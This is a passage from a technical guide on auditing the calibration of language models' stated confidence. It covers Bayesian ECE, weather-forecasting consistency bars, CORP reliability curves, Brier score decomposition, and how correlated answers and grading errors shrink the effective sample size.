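Bayesian methods can also put an interval around binned ECE. Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, give each bin a beta posterior, draw a random accuracy from each, and calculate the binned ECE from these draws. Repeating this many times gives a posterior distribution for the binned ECE. (The paper also uses the posteriors to choose which answers to label.)

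Google's *Uncertainty Metrics* library has a similar function. The function puts one Dirichlet prior on all the combinations of bin and outcome, so the share of answers in each bin is uncertain too, and it models each bin's average confidence separately. The library's documentation cites papers for most of its other calibration measures but none for this one. It also misprints the last formula, using the share of answers that are both right and in the bin in place of the bin's weight and its accuracy. The documentation for TensorFlow's *tfp.stats.expected_calibration_error* suggests the Bayesian function as an alternative to ordinary binned ECE when some bins have few samples.

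The Bayesian version expresses the uncertainty but does not remove the upward bias. Every draw is an average of absolute gaps, which can't be negative, so the posterior can't centre on zero. For a calibrated model with well-filled bins, the Bayesian version can increase the bias. The observed accuracy in each bin differs from the true accuracy by chance, and each posterior draw adds a second random deviation of about the same size. The two deviations together make the average absolute gap about √2 times as large. With 1,000 answers near 95% confidence in ten equal-count bins, ordinary binned ECE averages 1.7 points, while the mean of the Bayesian posterior averages about 2.4. A typical 95% credible interval would run from roughly 1.5 to 3.5 points, although the true error is zero.

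Ji, Logan and colleagues nevertheless found the Bayesian estimate more accurate than the ordinary one on five image and text datasets, especially with few labels. Their prior adds the equivalent of two answers to each bin, with an accuracy equal to the bin's average confidence. In a bin with one or two real answers, this pulls the estimated accuracy strongly towards that confidence, which more than offsets the added noise. For a calibrated model, the Bayesian estimate lowers the root-mean-square gap only in bins with four answers or fewer. The classifiers in the study were also clearly overconfident, and noise adds less to large gaps than to small ones.

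The posteriors for individual bins are more informative. With 100 labels, the credible intervals were too wide to show whether any of the five classifiers was miscalibrated. With 1,000 labels, the intervals showed overconfidence in every bin above 30% for one classifier. With the full test sets, they showed overconfidence in all five.

To estimate the overall error with a Bayesian method, an auditor can give the gaps a hierarchical prior with a mean of zero and a spread estimated from all the bins together. If the observed gaps are no larger than chance would produce, the estimated spread is small, which pulls the posterior for the calibration error towards zero. Calibration error can't be negative, so a credible interval that excludes zero is still not evidence of miscalibration. To test for miscalibration, the auditor can compare the posterior mean with simulated results for a calibrated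 model, as in the test based on kernel calibration error.

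## How do weather forecasters show the uncertainty of a reliability curve?

Weather forecasters faced this problem decades before machine-learning researchers did. They issue probabilities every day, and the weather grades every forecast for free. Even so, they often have few cases at any one probability. A forecast of whether the coming winter will be unusually warm gets one outcome a year, so 30 years of records contain only 30 winters. Meteorologists therefore worked out ways to show, on the reliability diagram itself, how far its points could stray from the diagonal by chance. (They call a calibrated forecast "reliable", which gave the diagram its name.)

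### Consistency bars

The usual method comes from Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*. It simulates the diagrams that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would produce. For an audit with n graded answers, the steps are:

1. Draw n stated confidences at random from those in the audit, with replacement.
2. Draw an outcome for each as if the confidence were true, so that an answer marked 99% is right with a probability of exactly 99%.
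3. Sort the simulated answers into the same bins as the real ones and calculate the accuracy in each bin.
4. Repeat this several hundred times.
5. For each bin, plot the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the simulated accuracies.

The consistency bars lie around the diagonal, and a point outside its bar is evidence of miscalibration. The function *Reliability diagram for probability forecasts* in the R package SpecsVerification uses ten equal-width bins, 500 repetitions and 95% bars by default.

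If every answer in a bin has the same stated confidence, such as a value the model often gives, the auditor can skip the simulation and calculate the bars from the binomial distribution. The table gives the 5th to 95th percentile range.

| Stated confidence | Bar with 100 answers | Bar with 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% to 95% | 88.4% to 91.5% |
| 95% | 91% to 98% | 93.8% to 96.1% |
| 99% | 97% to 100% | 98.5% to 99.5% |

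The bar at 99% allows proportionally more errors than the bar at 90%, even though the bars are shortest at 99% and the diagram looks most precise there. With 100 answers, the 99% bar allows three errors where a calibrated model would average one, and the 90% bar allows 15 where it would average ten. A point falls below the 99% bar only if the batch contains four or more errors. The earlier test of 100 answers used the same rule and missed a true accuracy of 97% about two times in three.

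The bar at 99% also extends to 100%, so no result could show underconfidence. The top of the bar drops below 100% only with 299 or more answers, the same minimum as in the zero-error rule for a limit of 1%.

With token probabilities, the answers in a bin have slightly different confidences. *Confidence intervals for the reliability diagram* (Verkade, 2023) proposes calculating the bars from the Poisson binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes when each case has its own probability. This gives nearly the same result as the simulation. In a bin with half its answers at 91% and half at 99%, the simulated bars are only about 2% longer, because redrawing the confidences changes how many answers have each one. With either method, overconfidence in some answers can still cancel out underconfidence in others in the same bin.

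### Probability paper

Near 100%, an ordinary reliability diagram squeezes the most important differences into a few millimetres. Bröcker and Smith also plot the same information on "probability paper", where the height of a point shows how likely a calibrated forecaster would be to get an accuracy that low or lower.

Suppose a model makes 15 errors in 100 answers marked 90% and four errors in 100 answers marked 99%. A calibrated model would do at least this badly in 7.3% of batches at 90%, but in only 1.8% of batches at 99%. On the ordinary diagram, the 90% result looks worse because its point is five percentage points below the diagonal and the 99% point is only three below. On probability paper, the 99% point is lower, and it is the only one below the 5% line. Every bar there runs from 5% to 95%, so the reader can compare bins directly.

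*Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables* (Pinson, McSharry and Madsen, 2010) describes this format as attractive because it makes consistency bars simple to present and interpret. The format suits language models even better than weather forecasts, since so many of the models' stated confidences are close to 100%. However, it doesn't show the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. With 100,000 answers marked 99%, an accuracy of 98.9% would fall below the 0.1% line, although few users would care about a gap of 0.1 percentage points. An auditor should therefore publish the ordinary diagram as well.

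### Bars around the diagonal or around the curve?

Consistency bars test whether the model could be perfectly calibrated. A range for its true accuracy instead requires a confidence interval around the observed value, or a confidence band for the whole reliability curve.

Suppose a batch of 100 answers given with 99% confidence contains two errors. The observed accuracy of 98% is inside the consistency bar, which runs from 97% to 100%. The exact 90% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from 93.8% to 99.6%. Both the bar and the interval are compatible with perfect calibration, but only the interval shows that the model might be making about six times as many errors as its confidence implies.

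Readers can easily confuse consistency bars with confidence intervals, since both appear as vertical bars on the same diagram. The confidence interval is more useful for an audit that has to support a claim of good calibration. A short consistency bar isn't evidence of good calibration, because a badly overconfident model that gave the same number of answers at the same stated confidence would have an equally short one.

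### Letting the data choose the bins

Both kinds of bar depend on the bins, and the choice of bins can matter a lot. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plot 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, from July to September 2016. The diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins look very different, and only the one with 10 has a sharp upward spike. This instability is unsurprising because each bin holds only about nine forecasts on average. If the chance of rain is 40% each day, the observed frequency over nine days has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

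Their alternative, CORP, assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as stated confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues use the same assumption for their sweep estimator, but they keep the number of answers in each bin equal. CORP sets the bin boundaries from the data, using the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The algorithm starts with a separate bin for each distinct confidence. It then merges neighboring bins whenever the lower-confidence bin has the higher accuracy, and continues until no such pair is left.

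The table applies this to eight answers.

| Stated confidence | 60% | 65% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (1 = right) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated accuracy | 0% | 50% | 50% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

The right answer at 65% comes before a wrong one at 70%, so the algorithm merges them into a bin with an accuracy of 50%. The same happens at 85% and 90%. The answer at 80% is right, so its accuracy of 100% is higher than the new bin's, and the algorithm merges all three into a bin with an accuracy of 67%. The estimates now rise from left to right, so the algorithm stops.

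The method revealed a weakness in the ensemble forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) at Niamey. An ensemble forecast runs the same weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions and uses the share of runs with rain as the probability of rain. The method put all forecasts between 40% and 81% into one bin, in which it rained 48% of the time. Within that range, the data showed no sign that rain was more likely when the forecast was higher.

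When forecasts take only a few values, the error in the estimated curve at each value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, so halving the error takes four times as many cases. When forecasts are continuous, the bins have to get narrower as the sample grows, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3) and halving it takes eight times as many. The software treats forecasts as discrete when all distinct values are at least one percentage point apart, so verbal confidences in whole percentages count as discrete and token probabilities as continuous.

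Equal-count bins can achieve the same rate for continuous forecasts if their number grows with the cube root of the sample size. But in simulations by Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, CORP had a smaller average error at every sample size, except when the curve was nearly horizontal, where a very small number of bins did slightly better. An audit in which almost all confidences are near 99% resembles this exception, because accuracy then barely changes across the sample.

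CORP also has a weakness at the top of the scale, where it estimates 100% accuracy for every answer above the most confident error, as in the table. If the true accuracy there is 99% and the confidences are continuous, this run of correct answers has an average length of 99, however large the audit is. The curve therefore shows perfect accuracy at the confidences that matter most, and readers need a confidence interval to see that 99 answers without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

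CORP changes little with verbal confidences, because each stated value starts as its own bin and CORP merges two bins only when the lower value has the higher observed accuracy.

### Many bars at once

If a diagram has ten bins, each with a 90% bar, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has one point outside its bar on average, and at least one in 65% of diagrams. A single point outside its bar is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration.

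The simplest solution is to divide the 10% risk of a false alarm among the bars, which makes each one a 99% bar. For 100 answers marked 99%, this moves the lower end of the bar from 97% to 96%. False alarms are rarer at high confidences than the nominal 10% suggests, because errors come in whole numbers. In this example, a calibrated model falls outside the original 90% bar in only 1.8% of batches.

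A confidence band that covers the whole curve at once is harder to construct. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) builds one from the exact binomial interval, again assuming that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. For any unbroken stretch of answers sorted by stated confidence, the interval gives upper and lower limits on average accuracy. Accuracy at the stretch's lowest confidence can't exceed that average, so the upper limit also applies to that confidence and every confidence below it. By the same reasoning, the lower limit applies to the stretch's highest confidence and every confidence above it. At each confidence, the band uses the tightest limits from any stretch.

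To make the whole band hold with 95% confidence, the method has to divide the 5% risk among all these limits, and N distinct confidences produce N² + N limits. For 1,000 token probabilities, each limit gets a risk of about 5 in 100 million. The upper limit on the error rate after n answers without an error is then about 17/n, instead of the 3/n given by the rule of three. For a model that states 20 different verbal confidences, it is about 9/n. Such a model would need about 900 error-free answers marked 99%, instead of 299, to support an error rate below 1% from those answers alone.

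Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues say that the bands need at least 5,000 observations to be reasonably narrow. The bands are narrower where accuracy is close to 0 or 100%, which helps in an audit of high confidences. They are also conservative: in simulations where accuracy rose with confidence, the 95% bands contained the true curve at more than 99.8% of points on average. This is partly because a band designed to contain the whole curve at once will contain it more often at any single point.

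Testing the assumption that accuracy rises with confidence takes even more data than using it, so an audit of ordinary size has to rely on the assumption without being able to test it. If the assumption is badly wrong, the upper and lower limits can cross, which reveals the problem. In one simulated example, accuracy fell from 64% to 36% as confidence rose through the middle of the scale. The limits crossed in only 14% of simulations with 1,024 observations and in 81% with 2,048. When accuracy fell by only eight points, the limits crossed in just 16% of simulations, even with 16,384 observations.

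### Reversing the burden of proof

Tests that start by assuming perfect calibration tend to pass poor models in small samples and reject good ones in very large samples. A confidence band lets the auditor reverse the test by assuming that the calibration gap exceeds some tolerance somewhere on the curve, and accepting the model only if the whole band lies within that tolerance of the diagonal. A small sample produces a wide band, so a lack of data no longer helps a model pass. The earlier test for a company that tolerates a 2% error rate works the same way, but for a single stated confidence.

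Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues demonstrate the difference with three statistical models that predict low birth weight. They fitted the models to records of US births from 2017 and checked them on a million other births. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a standard method that compares predicted and observed counts in bins, rejected all three with near certainty. But for one model, the confidence band contained the diagonal everywhere. At a predicted risk of 5%, that model's band for the true risk ran from 4.6% to 6.7%.

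The two results are compatible. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test can detect smaller gaps, and this model may well have some. The band shows how large they could be. At a predicted risk of 5%, the model would meet a tolerance of two percentage points but not a tolerance of one. Even with a million births, the true risk could be a third higher than predicted, so whether the model is good enough depends on its use. For a language model's answers marked 95%, the equivalent would be an error rate of up to 6.7% instead of 5%.

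### Splitting the Brier score

Forecasters also summarise the diagram in a number. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\hat a_b - s_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\hat a_b - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here s_b is the stated confidence in bin b, â_b is the observed accuracy there, and ā is the overall accuracy. Reliability is the squared calibration error, so a lower value is better. Resolution measures how well the confidences separate answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. The formula is exact if all the answers in a bin have the same confidence.

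In an earlier example, a model was right on 95% of the answers it marked 99% and on 74% of those it marked 70%, with equal numbers of each. Its Brier score is 0.1216, which is reliability (0.0016) minus resolution (0.0110) plus uncertainty (0.1310). The four-point calibration gap at both confidence levels accounts for only 1.3% of the score, so ranking models by Brier score is a poor way to compare their calibration.

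In a finite sample, noise inflates the reliability term just as it inflates binned ECE. In *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, Ferro and Fricker (2012) introduced the correction that the debiased squared error uses and proved that no decomposition can be completely unbiased. One reason is that a bin with a single answer gives no information about its own noise, so the correction has to leave it out.

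Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, applied the correction to ten years of daily forecasts for Dresden. Each forecast gave the probability that the next day's maximum temperature would be more than 5°C above normal for the season. With ten bins, the correction reduced the reliability term from 0.00091 to 0.00041, which lowers the typical gap from 3.0 to 2.0 percentage points. The corrected value had a standard error of 0.00045, so more than 3,600 forecasts were not enough to show that they were miscalibrated.

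The correction makes less difference to the accuracy of a single result. Siegert simulated 100 audits of 250 forecasts with a large known calibration error. Correcting the estimates reduced their average squared error by only about 5%, because most of that error came from random variation between audits rather than bias.

The same noise makes recalibration look too effective. Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, shows that the uncorrected decomposition overstates how much a forecaster could improve the score by adjusting the probabilities. If a model is already calibrated, replacing its confidences with the accuracies observed in each bin will improve the Brier score on the audited answers and worsen it by the same amount, on average, on new ones. An auditor should therefore measure the benefit of any adjustment on answers that were not used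 to choose it.

CORP's version of the decomposition measures miscalibration by how much the fitted curve would improve the Brier score. The table gives the results for Niamey.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Past rainfall frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Statistically corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
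| Logistic regression | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The ensemble's score is worse than 0.244, the score a forecaster would have got by giving the season's average frequency of rain every day. The ensemble has better discrimination than two of the other methods, so its poor score is due to miscalibration.

The miscalibration term can never be negative, which Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan count as an advantage. This also means that its average is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. With 92 forecasts and the amount of randomness in these data, chance alone would contribute at least about 0.01. Most of the miscalibration of the two best methods could therefore be noise, and the difference between 0.018 and 0.017 is too small to show which method is better calibrated.

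### When one day resembles the next

All these methods treat the cases as independent, but one day's weather resembles the next day's, so a week of rain from a single storm system is closer to one test of a forecast than to seven.

Pinson and colleagues measured how correlation between time steps affects consistency bars for forecasts of continuous quantities such as wind power. Such a forecast might give a level that output has a 30% chance of falling below, and an auditor checks whether output falls below that level 30% of the time. They simulated perfectly calibrated forecasts for 400 successive time steps, with a correlation of 0.74 between neighbouring steps that weakened as steps got further apart. Ordinary 90% consistency bars contained the observed frequency only 54% to 67% of the time. In the middle of the probability range, the 400 steps carried about as much information as 85 independent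 ones. When the correlation was stronger and cyclical, the bars contained the observed frequency only 45% to 60% of the time.

To correct this, Pinson and colleagues simulate sequences with the same correlation pattern as the real data and calculate the bars from those. In their tests, this brought coverage back to between 83% and 91%. The user has to choose how far back in time the correlation extends, and too short a span gives bars that are too narrow.

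They then applied the method to forecasts of wind power in western Denmark from three periods, two with 600 forecasts each and a third with 800. The third period had the widest bars despite having the most forecasts, because its correlations were stronger. In one of the shorter periods, the points were far enough from the diagonal to look like miscalibration, but they were all inside the bars.

For yes-or-no events such as rain, the problem may be smaller. Pinson and colleagues point out that forecasts with the same probability are often scattered over the season, so neighbouring days tend to fall in different bins. An audit of a language model is less likely to benefit from such scattering. The order of the questions doesn't matter, but several questions about the same passage can produce related errors, and the model may well give all of them 99% confidence, which puts them in the same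 bin.

### Practice at forecast centres

Everyday diagrams are simpler than the research literature suggests. *Probability Verification*, from the US weather agency NOAA, uses fixed bins ten percentage points wide, with midpoints from 5% to 95%. These bins are reasonable for rain forecasts, which cover most of the scale, but they would put nearly all of a language model's answers of interest in the top bin. More careful methods are available in standard software. For example, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's forecast-verification code includes Ferro and Fricker's corrected decomposition.

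Seasonal forecasters have gone furthest in turning an uncertain reliability curve into a rating for the public. Weisheimer and Palmer (2014) wrote *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts* in response to a question in a British government report about how good such forecasts were on a scale of 1 to 5. They studied ECMWF forecasts for 30 years of summers and winters in 21 regions. Each forecast gave the probability that a season would be among the warmest, coldest, wettest or driest third.

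Weisheimer and Palmer (2014) tested seasonal climate forecasts by fitting a straight line to the reliability diagram for each region and event, weighting each point by its number of forecasts. A slope of 1 indicates perfect calibration, and a slope of zero means the forecast probability is unrelated to how often the event happens. They resampled the data 1,000 times to get a 75% interval for the slope, then used the slope and its interval to sort the forecasts into five classes: 5 ("perfect"), 4 ("still very useful"), 3 ("marginally useful"), 2 ("not useful") and 1 ("dangerously useless"). Forecasts of warm winters in the Sahel were in class 5, and forecasts of dry summers in northern Europe were in class 1.

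To reach class 5, the interval has to include a slope of 1 and lie entirely in the region where the forecasts beat the long-term average. The second condition keeps a forecast from getting the top grade just because it has little data, since a small sample gives a wide interval that extends outside that region. But a 75% interval misses the true slope about a quarter of the time, so at least that share of perfectly calibrated forecasts would fall short of class 5.

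An auditor could grade language models in a similar way, but would also need to set a limit on the mean calibration gap. A language model that is five points overconfident at every stated confidence would have a slope of exactly 1, so the slope alone would not show the error. Weisheimer and Palmer avoid this problem by defining a warm season separately for forecasts and observations, as the warmest third of each. This removes any general tendency to forecast warmth too often and forces the line through the point where both frequencies are one third.

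This slope, like Cox's, would be hard to estimate from a narrow range of confidences. Another of Bröcker's recommendations is easier to apply to language models. Bröcker (2008), in *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts*, advises dividing forecasts into groups and checking each group separately, since forecasts can look reliable overall but be unreliable within some groups. For a language model, the groups could be subjects or languages, but each group needs enough graded answers of its own.

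## What in language-model data makes the nominal sample size misleading?

The sample sizes in the previous sections count independent answers with correct grades. An audit of a language model often has fewer of these than its nominal sample size. Answers to the same or similar questions tend to be right or wrong together, some grades are wrong, and most answers have one of only a few stated confidences.

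### Answers that fail together

Suppose an auditor asks 300 questions and collects ten answers to each, for 3,000 graded answers. A model that has a fact wrong will often get it wrong every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions, then asked each question three more times. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three extra answers. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same with two of its eight errors.

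The intraclass correlation, r, measures how alike the answers to one question are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if every answer to a question gets the same grade. With k answers per question, the correlation increases the variance of an average by the factor

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (k-1)\,r$$

The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced this idea in 1965, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect. If r is 0.5, ten answers per question have a design effect of 5.5, so the 3,000 answers give about as much information as 545 independent ones. Confidence intervals have to be √5.5, or about 2.3, times as wide as they would be if all the answers were independent.

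Ignoring the correlation produces false alarms. If all 3,000 answers have the same stated confidence, a two-sided test that treats them as independent flags a perfectly calibrated model in about 40% of audits instead of 5%. Ignoring the correlation also overstates the evidence from an audit that finds no errors. If r is 1, finding no errors in ten answers to each of 30 questions supports an error rate below 9.5%, but treating the 300 answers as independent would lower that bound to 1%.

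Among answers with the same stated confidence, r depends on how concentrated the errors are. If answers marked 99% have a true error rate of 1%, r is zero when every question has the same 1% chance of an error. It is about 0.5 when all the errors come from 2% of the questions and the model gets each of those wrong half the time.

When an audit pools answers with different stated confidences, the relevant correlation is between the answers' values of outcome minus confidence, rather than between their outcomes. A model that lowers its confidence on hard questions reduces this correlation.

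### Questions with a common source

Different questions can be related too. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made by changing the names and numbers in a fixed list of templates. For a small open model, the correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74. By the formula, 100 problems from ten templates are worth only 13 independent ones. Over repeated draws, the measured accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 points with ten templates and 2.7 points with 100. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 51% of the time.

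The correlation between related questions varies greatly between benchmarks. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, each rule generates about 45 questions, and the correlation within a rule is about 0.9. The design effect is about 40, which leaves an effective sample size of around 130 and widens the margin of error on accuracy from 1.2 points to 7.5. Qiu found a median correlation of only 0.03 between programming tasks from the same software repository in SWE-bench Verified. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

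An auditor can usually avoid estimating r by averaging the differences between outcome and confidence within each group of related answers, then calculating the standard error from those averages. This method needs enough groups, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a standard minimum of about 50. Qiu tried a similar method, resampling whole groups, and the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 85% of the time with ten templates and never with a single repository. With so few groups, the auditor has to take r from earlier results on similar questions. When Qiu did this, the intervals contained the true accuracy between 93% and 98% of the time.

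### A kernel test for repeated answers

Averaging by question is enough for the mean calibration gap but not for a test of the whole reliability curve. The kernel calibration error described earlier takes pairs of answers and multiplies their differences between outcome and confidence. If two answers to the same question share an error, the product of their differences is large and positive even for a calibrated model.

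Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, multiply only across different questions. With J questions, kᵢ answers to question i, u for outcome minus confidence and K for the kernel, their estimate is

$$\frac{1}{J(J-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\;\frac{1}{k_i k_j}\sum_{a\in i}\sum_{b\in j} u_a\,u_b\,K(a,b)$$

The estimate is unbiased however strongly the answers to one question depend on each other, and every question counts equally however many answers it has. The test finds a cut-off by averaging the results for each question, subtracting the overall mean, multiplying each difference by a random number from a standard normal distribution and recalculating the statistic. This is repeated many times, and the test indicates miscalibration if the original statistic exceeds 95% of the recalculated values.

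Pairing all the answers instead would add a bias of (k−1)/(Jk−1) times the average product within a question. For 300 questions with ten answers each, that factor is only 0.003, but if r is 0.5 and all the stated confidences are the same, the bias is about three times the standard deviation the statistic would have if the answers were independent.

The guarantee on false alarms holds only as the number of questions grows. In simulations with seven calibrated models, Dey and colleagues found false-alarm rates between 4.9% and 5.9%. A version that learned which features to examine had a rate of 6.3%.

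The kernel can also compare features other than confidence. Dey and colleagues give the example of a model that states 80% confidence in every answer and gets 80% of them right, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. Its calibration error is zero, but a kernel that distinguishes questions about units of time from other questions would reveal the problem.

### More answers or more questions?

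Extra answers to the same N questions soon add little information, because the effective sample size cannot exceed N/r. The table gives the effective sample size for 300 questions.

| Answers per question | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 545 | 400 | 333 |
| 10 | 1,579 | 545 | 366 |
| 100 | 2,752 | 594 | 374 |
| Unlimited | 3,000 | 600 | 375 |

Detecting that answers given with 99% confidence are right only 98% of the time takes 905 independent answers. If the correctness of answers to the same question has a correlation (r) of 0.5, an auditor with 500 questions needs about 5,000 answers to get the same information. With 400 questions and the same correlation, no number of answers would be enough.

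Whether repeated answers are worthwhile depends on their cost relative to new questions. If a new question costs C times as much as another answer to an existing one, the cheapest design uses about √(C(1−r)/r) answers per question. For C = 100, that is ten answers if r is 0.5 and five if r is 0.8. A high C is realistic when experts write the questions and software grades the answers. With an existing question set, new questions cost little until they run out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in estimated accuracy on MMLU's exam questions.

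Some tasks do need many answers per question. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's confidence matches its chance of solving a given question. It estimates that chance from 100 answers to each question, which gives a 95% margin of error of at most ten percentage points. Fewer answers would widen that margin and inflate the squared difference between confidence and estimated accuracy, just as noise inflates the squared gap in a bin.

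Sampling 100 answers per question doesn't determine how many questions are needed. At 100 answers per problem, the reported standard error of gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, falls to about 0.56 percentage points, but this covers only the randomness of the answers. The model solves about 69% of recent AIME problems. Combining that accuracy with the 0.56-point figure implies that the choice of 30 problems adds a standard error of about six points.

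Repeated answers also help when comparing two models on the same questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) distinguishes the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise due to sampling answers, and notes that averaging more answers reduces only the sampling noise. Similar models tend to fail on the same questions, so much of the question noise cancels when their accuracies are compared, and most of the remaining noise usually comes from sampling answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing two models question by question and averaging repeated answers cut the standard error of the difference from 6 points to 1 or 2. Comparisons of calibration should benefit in the same way if the two models' gaps between confidence and accuracy are also correlated across questions.

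*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, recommends collecting a few answers to each question, then collecting more for the questions whose results vary most. This is risky at high confidence. If a model gets a question wrong one time in ten, five initial answers will all be right 59% of the time, and the question will then get no more answers. Questions with an early error do get more answers, and because most of those are right, the measured error rate for these questions falls. A simple average across questions therefore makes the error rate look too low.

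### Wrong keys and wrong grades

Suppose a model is right on 99% of the answers it marks 99%, but the answer key or grader marks 1% of right answers wrong. If a is the true accuracy, f the share of right answers marked wrong and g the share of wrong answers marked right, then

$$\text{observed accuracy} = a(1-f) + (1-a)\,g$$

With f = 1% and g = 0, the observed accuracy is 98.0%, and the model appears to make twice as many errors as it should. The exact test for overconfidence is as likely to flag this calibrated model as one that is really right 98% of the time. That probability is 80% with 905 answers and more than 99% with 3,000, so a larger sample makes the false result more likely.

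When a model is rarely wrong, accepting wrong answers distorts the measured error rate less than rejecting correct ones, because there are few wrong answers to misgrade. If the grader accepts one wrong answer in ten, the measured error rate is 0.9% when the true rate is 1%.

Grading mistakes distort results most at high confidence. In the example, they account for half of the apparent errors at 99% confidence, whereas with the same grader they would account for only 4% of the apparent errors among a calibrated model's answers at 80%.

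Real graders can be much worse than this. Meyer and colleagues first graded their trivia answers by matching them to a list of accepted answers, which gave accuracies of 86% for DeepSeek Flash and 88% for Claude Sonnet 5. They then checked every apparent error by hand. The matching had rejected "James Hazell" because the list had only "Hazell", and one key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. Correcting the grades raised accuracy by four percentage points for DeepSeek and three for Sonnet, and excluding one disputed question brought the final figures to 90.9% and 91.9%. The matching had rejected 3% to 4% of the right answers, and about a third of the answers it marked wrong were not clearly wrong.

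Using a language model as the grader doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the same study, Sonnet 5 compared 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia and marked 20 as contradicted. Meyer and colleagues inspected those 20 labels and changed 15 of them to "supported" or "insufficient evidence".

Other researchers have looked for wrong keys in published benchmarks, mostly among questions on which models disagree with the key or with each other.

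- In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 judged the keys of 612 questions, most of which had divided or defeated the tested models. After a second review, 125 keys remained in doubt. Removing those questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points.
- *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer against the key. The key was wrong for 23.8% of them and right for 65.4%.
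- *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the pattern of answers from 114 models to flag suspicious items in seven benchmarks. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

The high percentages apply only to questions flagged as suspicious, not to whole benchmarks. For an audit of high confidences, the 3% among unflagged items is more worrying. It includes subjective items as well as wrong keys, but if 3% of keys were wrong, a true accuracy of 99% would look like 96%. The cybersecurity result also shows why an auditor shouldn't assume a key is wrong just because most models' answers differ from it.

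The easiest remedy is to recheck every apparent error at high confidence. A calibrated model with this grader would have about 18 apparent errors in 905 answers. But rechecking errors alone can only raise the measured accuracy, so the auditor should also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right. The person rechecking shouldn't know the stated confidence or the original grade.

### Crowded confidence scales

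A large sample can contain very few answers at the confidence an auditor wants to check, as the earlier figures for GPT-5.2 showed. The table gives the distributions Dai and Wang found for all six of their models.

| Model | Most common value | Share of answers | Share of the three most common values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% |
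| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% |

When each model stated its most common confidence value, its accuracy was between 10 and 29 percentage points below that value. Smaller models' stated confidence can be even more concentrated. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven models stated at least 95% confidence on more than 87% of trials.

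Changing the confidence scale doesn't reliably spread out the ratings. When Dai and Wang restricted the scale to 60 to 100, the models' ratings still clustered near the top. A scale from 0 to 20 improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but its top two values correspond to 95% and 100%, so a model can't use it to state 99%.

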